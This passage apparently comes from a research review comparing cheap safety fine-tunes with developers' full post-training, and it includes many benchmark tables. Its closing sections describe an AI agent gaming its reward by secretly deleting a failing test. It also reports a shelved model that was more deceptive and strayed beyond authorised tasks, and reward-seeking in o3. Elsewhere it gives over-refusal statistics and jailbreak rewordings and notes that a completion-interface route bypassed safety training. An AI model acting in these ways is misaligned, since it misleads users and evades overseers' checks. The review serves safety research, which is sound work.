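The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the direction, and Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt to the patch. Because the patch only multiplies a signal that the fine-tuned model still produces, it cannot help if that signal has disappeared.

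### The methods side by side

The safety results below come from different tests, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Method | Starting model | Safety data | Reported cost or work | Change in safety | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples in instruction tuning | LLaMA 7B, base | 500 to 1,000 examples, plus 20,000 general ones | Two chips; no price | Substantially fewer harmful answers | Exaggerated caution on over half of 50 harmless requests with 2,000 examples |
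| DPO | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2,153 to 6,410 pairs | Up to about $3 or $20 in chip rental | Attack success rate down 10 to 30 points | Over-refusal above 20% in Llama 70B |
| Rank-1 LoRA | DeepSeek reasoning models, 7B to 14B | DirectRefusal | No price | Similar to training all weights | Reasoning mostly preserved; over-refusal not tested |
| Instruction tuning on STAR-1 | DeepSeek 7B | 1,000 examples | About 20 weight updates | AttaQ score up from 0.37 to 0.76 | Science score down 1.7 points |
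| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 requests | DeepSeek 7B | STAR-1 requests, no answers | Needs a reward model; no price | AttaQ score up from 0.37 to 0.78 | Reasoning preserved; over-refusal not tested |
| Beacon | Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe requests and safe answers | Needs a reward model; no price | Average error down from 19.6% to 1.9% | Over-refusal up from 0.4% to 1.2% |
| ESPG | VibeThinker-3B | 30 requests | 90,000 generated answers; judge cost unknown | Unsafe rate down from 15.4% to 9.9% | Mathematics preserved; over-refusal not properly tested |
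| Safety direction patch | Eight variants of Llama 3.2 1B | About 6,000 prompts, no training | One to two minutes on one chip | Safety score up about 8.5 points | Little change in over-refusal or general ability |

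## Do small fine-tunes match the full pipelines?

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that a DPO run costing about $3 can lower a model's attack success rate by 10 points or more. They used Llama and Qwen models that had already gone through their developers' post-training, so DPO added to that training. Testing whether a $3 run could replace that training would require starting from a base model.

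### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a base model gives unsafe answers to 60% of harmful requests, the official chat model to 6%, and the chat model with a small extra fine-tune to 3%. The fine-tune halves the unsafe rate, but it removes only 3 percentage points, compared with 54 for the full pipeline. To match the pipeline, the fine-tune would have to bring the base model from 60% to about 6% by itself.

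A fair test compares the developer's official release with a lightly trained copy of the same base model. Both models answer the same requests under the same settings, and the same judge grades their answers. The test also measures over-refusal and general usefulness, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score best.

Most studies of light methods do not meet these conditions. STAR-1, ESPG and the safety direction patch, for instance, started with models that had already had a lot of post-training. Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* that researchers often score each alignment method with metrics designed for it.

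Their own experiment at IBM shows how hard this is to avoid. They tested whether various models could recognise a harmful answer. Chat models replied "yes" or "no", but two of the "aligners", small models that rewrite another model's answers, kept producing rewrites instead. The team therefore counted an answer as harmful if the aligner had changed it by more than a set amount, which made the aligners' scores depend partly on that threshold.

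### Four base models and their official versions

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair comparison in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and tested them alongside the official chat model built on each base. Their instruction tuning used 16,000 general examples and 4,000 safety examples that each pair a harmful request with a refusal. They then applied DPO using preference data about safety.

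The test requests came from SORRY-Bench, in their original wording and in 20 altered versions. The table shows the unsafe rates for two of the four base models.

| Model and training | Original wording | Writing style changed | Persuasion added | Encoded | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69.6% | 60.7% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 63.1% |
| Instruction tuning | 16.8% | 13.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
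| Instruction tuning and DPO | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Official chat model | 3.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 78.2% | 65.1% | 18.7% | 0.7% | 60.5% |
| Instruction tuning | 43.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 26.4% |
| Official chat model | 6.4% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 8.1% |

The next table gives the average unsafe rate over all versions of the requests, and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

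| Base model | Unsafe: instruction tuning | Unsafe: with DPO | Unsafe: official | MMLU: instruction tuning | MMLU: with DPO | MMLU: official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 43.8 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.3% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 52.0 | 50.6 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 60.5 | 58.0 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30.2% | 3.8% | 34.5% | 48.3 | 41.5 | 59.5 |

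Instruction tuning alone left all three Llama models less safe than Meta's own versions. With DPO added, the lightly trained models were safer than the official ones in every case except Llama 2. A short two-stage run can therefore match or beat a full pipeline on this measure.

The official Llama 3 models did worse mainly because of requests translated into other languages, which account for about 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's average fulfilment rate. Without those requests, the official model would average 2.8%, the instruction-tuned one 7.2% and the one with DPO 0.7%. The base model fulfilled 63.1% of the translated requests, so the lightly trained model's low rate is probably not due to a failure to understand them. The model may refuse anything in an unfamiliar language, but the study did not test this.

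The result for Mistral is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small run that makes the model safer than the 7B Instruct release has beaten a pipeline with no documented safety stage. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, looked up how developers describe their models' safety training. Mistral's documentation states that 7B Instruct "does not have any moderation mechanism" and presents it as a demonstration that the base model is easy to fine-tune.

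### What the lightly trained models lack

After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 5 points below the official model on MMLU, and Llama 3.2 3B about 11 points below. (The Llama 2 and Mistral models have identical MMLU scores after DPO, so one may be a copying error.) Official pipelines also teach conversation, programming and tool use, which MMLU does not test, and 16,000 general examples are unlikely to teach these skills as well as Meta's post-training did.

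Hu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, but there is good reason to expect a lot of it. After Nguyen and colleagues tuned the same Llama 3.1 base model on plain answers, it refused well over half of XSTest's harmless requests. A model that refuses this often could do very well on SORRY-Bench and still be unusable as a product.

The best results came from the team's own method. It starts with instruction tuning on answers that include reasoning, then applies DPO to the reasoning and the final answer separately. A judge gives each part a harmfulness score, and the part in which the chosen and rejected texts differ more gets more weight:

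weight of the reasoning = difference in reasoning ÷ ( difference in reasoning + difference in answer )

If the reasoning scores differ by 0.2 and the answer scores by 0.6, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.25 and the answer 0.75. Average unsafe rates fell to between 0.6% and 3.4%, below the official model's in all four cases. On Llama 2, the method also scored 45.2 on MMLU, close to the official model's 45.5. This is the strongest case in the study for a light method, but GPT-4o judged both the training pairs and the test answers, so the models may have partly learned to produce what GPT-4o in particular rates highly.

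The method also needs careful tuning. On Llama 3.2 3B, a learning rate five times the best one cut the MMLU score from 48.5 to 26.1, about the level of random guessing, and made the model less safe.

### The same method on a finished model

Hu and colleagues also applied their method to the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which shows directly what a fine-tune inherits.

| Model | Average unsafe rate | MMLU |
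|---|---|---|
| Official chat model | 7.2% | 63.3 |
| Their method, from the base model | 0.8% | 58.3 |
| Their method, from the official model | 2.9% | 65.3 |

Fine-tuning Meta's official model instead of the base model gave an MMLU score seven points higher. The result was slightly less safe, mostly because it still fulfilled 9.1% of requests in other languages. Starting from the official model is clearly the better choice for someone who can download it, since the fine-tune more than halves the unsafe rate and Meta has already paid for the rest of the training. This option does not help a developer who has only a base model and is deciding whether to build a pipeline.

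ESPG also relied on earlier training. It brought VibeThinker-3B's safety back to about the level of its parent, Qwen2.5-3B, after later reasoning training had weakened it, but the model still retained much of Qwen's training.

### Which official model is the standard?

Matching "the full pipeline" can be easy or hard, because official releases differ so much. Latif and colleagues tested nine models with the same prompts and judge:

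| Models | Unsafe rate, AILuminate | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 2.5–4.3% | 3.4–5.5% |
| Three small Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models | 10.8–21.8% | 5.7–19.3% |
| Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5–55.2% | 53.6–58.2% |

The ninth model, VibeThinker-3B, had an unsafe rate in the same range as the small chat models, but it left many prompts unanswered. A fine-tune that lowered a model's unsafe rate to 10% would therefore match or beat most of the small open releases, but it would still give two to four times as many unsafe answers as the commercial models.

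Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found a similar spread among 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They averaged each model's worst results over five sets of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next did best, while Seed-OSS, the older Mistral models and the models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 did worst. Size did not explain the differences, and in several families the larger models were less safe. Three models released between July and September 2025 did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was a year older.

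Some of these models share a base, so the differences in safety between them must come from post-training. Alibaba's instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-Next, made from the same base model, differed considerably in safety. Distillation for reasoning could undo much of the earlier safety training. When the researchers added a leading phrase to AdvBench's harmful requests, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct responded unsafely to 7.9% of them, while the version that DeepSeek had further trained on R1's reasoning responded unsafely to 58.6%.

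A low rate of unsafe responses to plainly worded harmful requests can hide weaknesses in official models as well. Under the most effective of Latif and colleagues' rewordings, the Qwen3 models fulfilled 93% to 95% of harmful requests with thinking mode off and 98% to 99% with it on. The interface also matters. When Li, Zhen and colleagues sent AdvBench requests to DeepSeek V3.2 through its chat interface, 1.7% of the responses were unsafe. The rate was 40.6% when they sent the requests, undisguised, through an interface meant for filling gaps in text. DeepSeek's safety training evidently worked much better in the chat format than outside it.

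### What harmless fine-tuning does to official safety training

Many people who download an official model train it further on their own data, so its safety also has to survive that. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless datasets with LoRA. They then sent each model 5,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 adversarial ones. The results for Llama 3 were:

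| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe rate, plain requests | Unsafe rate, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medicine, answers reformatted | 4.5% | 70.3% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Python code, answers reformatted | 2.7% | 36.7% |
| Science and technology | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Science and technology, answers reformatted | 1.5% | 32.2% |

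Fine-tuning on programming data doubled the success rate of adversarial requests but did not change the rate for plain ones. A developer who tested the new model only with plain requests would have missed the increase.

The Singapore dataset did no harm, and the researchers noticed that its answers used headings and itemised lists. They had another model rewrite the other datasets' answers in that style without changing the content. This reduced or removed the damage to Llama 3. Chat models probably learned to write in a similar style during post-training, so the fine-tune has less to change.

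Formatting was only part of the explanation. Thousands of the Singapore answers also contained phrases such as "as an AI". After the team put these answers in the medical dataset's format, Llama 3's unsafe rate on plain requests was 3.1% with the phrases and 39.3% without them. Phrases that identify the model as an AI assistant seem to help preserve the refusals it learned in that role.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports more damage on plain requests. The researchers trained four official chat models for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, using two LoRA ranks.

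| Model | Before | After, rank 16 | After, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

They also propose a way to prevent most of this. SaLoRA passes everything the new LoRA weights produce through a fixed matrix,

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and U holds the main directions of a layer's output on about 300 harmful requests with safe answers. The matrix removes whatever the LoRA weights would add along those directions, much as gradient projection does with a training step. With this restriction, the unsafe rate of Llama 2 7B rose only to 3.5% at rank 16, and its accuracy on common-sense questions did not suffer. The test requests came from the same collection as the 300 used to build the matrix, so it may protect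 less well against other kinds of request.

### Is the damage typical?

Taraghi and colleagues report a much smaller average drop in safety. They fine-tuned four official chat models on harmless conversations in many different ways and kept 235 of the resulting models, leaving out those that failed to run or could no longer hold a useful conversation. The percentage of safe answers to 330 harmful requests fell by 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

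Results varied considerably around the average. Llama and Qwen models largely kept their scores, but Gemma models' scores fell significantly. LoRA tended to preserve or raise safety, whereas methods that train a set of artificial prompt tokens more often lowered it. Answers about child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy became less safe overall, but answers about malware became safer.

The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models for five passes over harmless data and tested them after each pass. Safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. For example, the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were best at their new task had unsafe rates between 3.6% and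 7.8%, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.1% before fine-tuning. The SaLoRA experiment stopped after one pass, so it may have tested the models when they were near their least safe.

### Do small fine-tunes last longer?

None of these studies put an official model and a lightly trained copy of its base through the same harmless fine-tune, so they can't directly show whose safety lasts longer. The indirect evidence gives no reason to expect the lightly trained copy to do better. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, a short fine-tune on school mathematics undid much of the safety that an ordinary base model had gained from instruction tuning. Official Llama 2 7B also lost much of its safety in the SaLoRA experiment, though it was tested on different requests and after different training.

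Qi and colleagues found that safety training in official models mainly changes how an answer opens. If that is true of both kinds of safety training, later training should be able to weaken either. The methods that lasted better, such as including safety data in pretraining or mid-training, require control over earlier stages, so they are available to a developer with a full pipeline but not to someone who starts with a finished model.

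### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

Vishnubhotla and colleagues used several sets of harmful requests, and in one case training appeared to make a model safer on one set and less safe on another. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen because they were unmistakably harmful.

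The choice of judge can have the same effect. They used two judges, one to check for harmful content and one to check for compliance with the request. As Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, harmful content became less common while compliance rose. Both judgements can be correct, since a model can respond to a harmful request without giving dangerous help.

Sometimes the judge is wrong. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter, such as "B". These replies gave no harmful help, but the judge marked many of them unsafe, and the measured rate of unsafe replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that answers are coherent before trusting a safety score.

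Results from separate studies are even harder to compare. On SORRY-Bench's original requests, Hu and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 7.5% for the official Llama 3.2 3B chat model, while Latif and colleagues measured 19.3%. The two teams used different judges, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and may have used different settings. If a new fine-tune scored 12% in a third study, whether it looked safer than the official model would depend on which published figure its developers used for comparison.

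With reasoning models, a judge can assess the final answer alone or the reasoning as well. Li, Zhen and colleagues tested four models on SORRY-Bench and found an average unsafe rate of 10.8% for answers alone and 16.3% when unsafe reasoning also counted. Judging the reasoning seems to be less reliable. When Hu and colleagues reworded their instructions to GPT-4o, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for final answers and 0.58 for reasoning.

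These problems cast more doubt on small differences than on large ones. Hu and colleagues found that DPO made Llama 3.1 8B safer than Meta's version in other languages (1.8% against 21.4%), and that result would probably hold with a different judge. The smaller gap on the original requests (2.5% against 3.4%) might not hold.

### Refusing in chat and behaving well as an agent

All these tests count harmful answers in a conversation. Small fine-tunes mostly target such answers too, since their training data pairs harmful requests with refusals or safe answers. An AI agent that uses tools must also keep to the task its user authorised, ignore instructions hidden in documents and report truthfully what it has done. NVIDIA trained a separate specialist model for hidden instructions alone. The 4,000 refusals that Hu and colleagues used include no comparable training for agents, so their models'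 low unsafe rates are no evidence of how those models would behave with access to someone's email.

A full pipeline doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has far more money and staff than any of the teams behind the small fine-tunes, yet its training still produced a model it was unwilling to release. Its tests did reveal the problem, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model may not have such tests.

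Reinforcement learning may encourage some of this behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't describe a released model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning, which is central to most 2026 recipes, can teach a model to do whatever it believes will score well.

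Suppose a coding agent is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests, and it learns that deleting a failing test is the quickest way to earn the reward. The user would want to know about the deletion, but the grader checks only whether the tests pass. An agent trained this way could delete the test without telling the user and still refuse every request in SORRY-Bench.
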